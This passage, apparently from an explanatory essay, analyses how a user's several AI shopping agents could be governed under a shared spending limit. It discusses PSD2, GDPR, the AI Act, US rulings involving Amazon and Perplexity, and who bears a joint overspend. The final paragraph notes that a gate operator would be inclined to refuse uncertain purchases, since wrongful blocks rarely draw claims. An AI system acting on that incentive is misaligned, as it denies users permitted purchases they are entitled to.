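Maya's case doesn't fit neatly into any tier. She has authority over all three agents, as a single organisation would, and can dismiss any of them. But she can't change their software, so she needs the vendors to agree on rules as if they were partners, and some of the shops have no relationship with the vendors. Reid and colleagues don't directly analyse interactions between consumers' agents, so their framework helps to sort the controls but doesn't establish who would apply them in Maya's case. They make no policy recommendations, but they warn that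 misaligned incentives cause new failures in the federated tier, and the Amazon disputes fit that description well.

A federated arrangement for Maya's agents would need rules for message formats and for admitting and expelling agents, and vendors would have to know those rules. If the gate refused a request from agent C, vendor C would want a reason it could challenge, but a reason such as "agent B has just spent $200" would reveal a competitor's sale. An outside auditor could resolve this by comparing refusal rates for similar requests from different vendors, without showing either vendor the other's data.

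### Laws on records and access

The law could require companies to join such an arrangement, and the closest existing example is in banking. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a licensed company may read a customer's payment account or start a payment from it if the customer agrees. The bank can't insist on a contract with that company first, and it may refuse access only for objective reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent use. This resembles certified delegation, with the licence as the certificate. The directive covers only payment accounts, so it doesn't oblige Amazon to admit a shopping agent or a mail service to admit agent A.

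Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a user in the EU can ask each vendor and account provider for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, and they normally have a month to answer. For data she provided herself, she can in many cases ask for a machine-readable copy or, where technically feasible, have one company send it directly to another. She could use these rights to assemble a shared record after something went wrong, but a month is far too slow for a gate that has to decide about a coat. The companies also don't have to use the same task identifiers or even the same time zone in their records.

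Neither law requires vendor C to ask an outside gate before it acts. The AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems don't require it either, since a system can keep a full log of its own actions without sharing a budget with anyone. The technical standards for shared decisions and revocation signals are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

In the US, the Amazon litigation has so far made it hard for Amazon to use hacking laws to keep out an agent that works from the customer's own browser. But the August ruling doesn't require Amazon to let any agent in, and it can still use technical blocks, as it did with Muse. A shop that can lawfully block agents can also refuse one that a gate operator has approved.

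### Who bears a joint loss

Suppose the agents have bought both the chair and the coat, and Maya has spent $650. Each vendor can show that its agent bought something she had asked for, within the limit as its gate calculated it. Maya would not have overspent if either agent had bought nothing, so both purchases caused the overspend, but it isn't clear that either vendor did anything wrong.

The bank would probably not refund Maya. US rules on electronic transfers from bank accounts protect customers against unauthorised transfers, but these don't include transfers by a person to whom the customer has given her card or login, unless she has told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. If the law treats agent C as such a person, Maya gave it access. If the law treats it as a tool, as the Ninth Circuit did under the CFAA, she made the payment herself. She seems to bear the loss in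 both cases. Credit card rules likewise limit her loss only when the person who uses the card had no authority to use it.

No court appears to have settled who is responsible for what AI agents do online. Mondaq's *Web Scraping Digest* notes that the Perplexity ruling leaves this question open, and that the judges found little or no earlier case law. The ruling suggests that a developer isn't automatically responsible for its agent's actions, even when its servers guide each step. But the case concerned access to a computer, and a court could reason differently about a faulty product or a broken promise to respect a budget.

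Maya's best protection may come from private companies. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, and Stripe's Link guarantees free returns on purchases that agents make through it. That would get her money back for the coat without anyone having to decide who was at fault, but it wouldn't help with the non-refundable train ticket or the leaked job offer.

A shared gate would change who is responsible. If its operator had promised to enforce the $600 limit and approved both purchases, Maya could point to one company that broke its promise. The operator would want to exclude from that promise any purchases that never reached the gate, such as a chair that B bought with a gift balance. It would also have a reason to refuse purchases when unsure, because Maya could claim compensation for a purchase it wrongly allowed but would rarely bother to claim for one it wrongly blocked.
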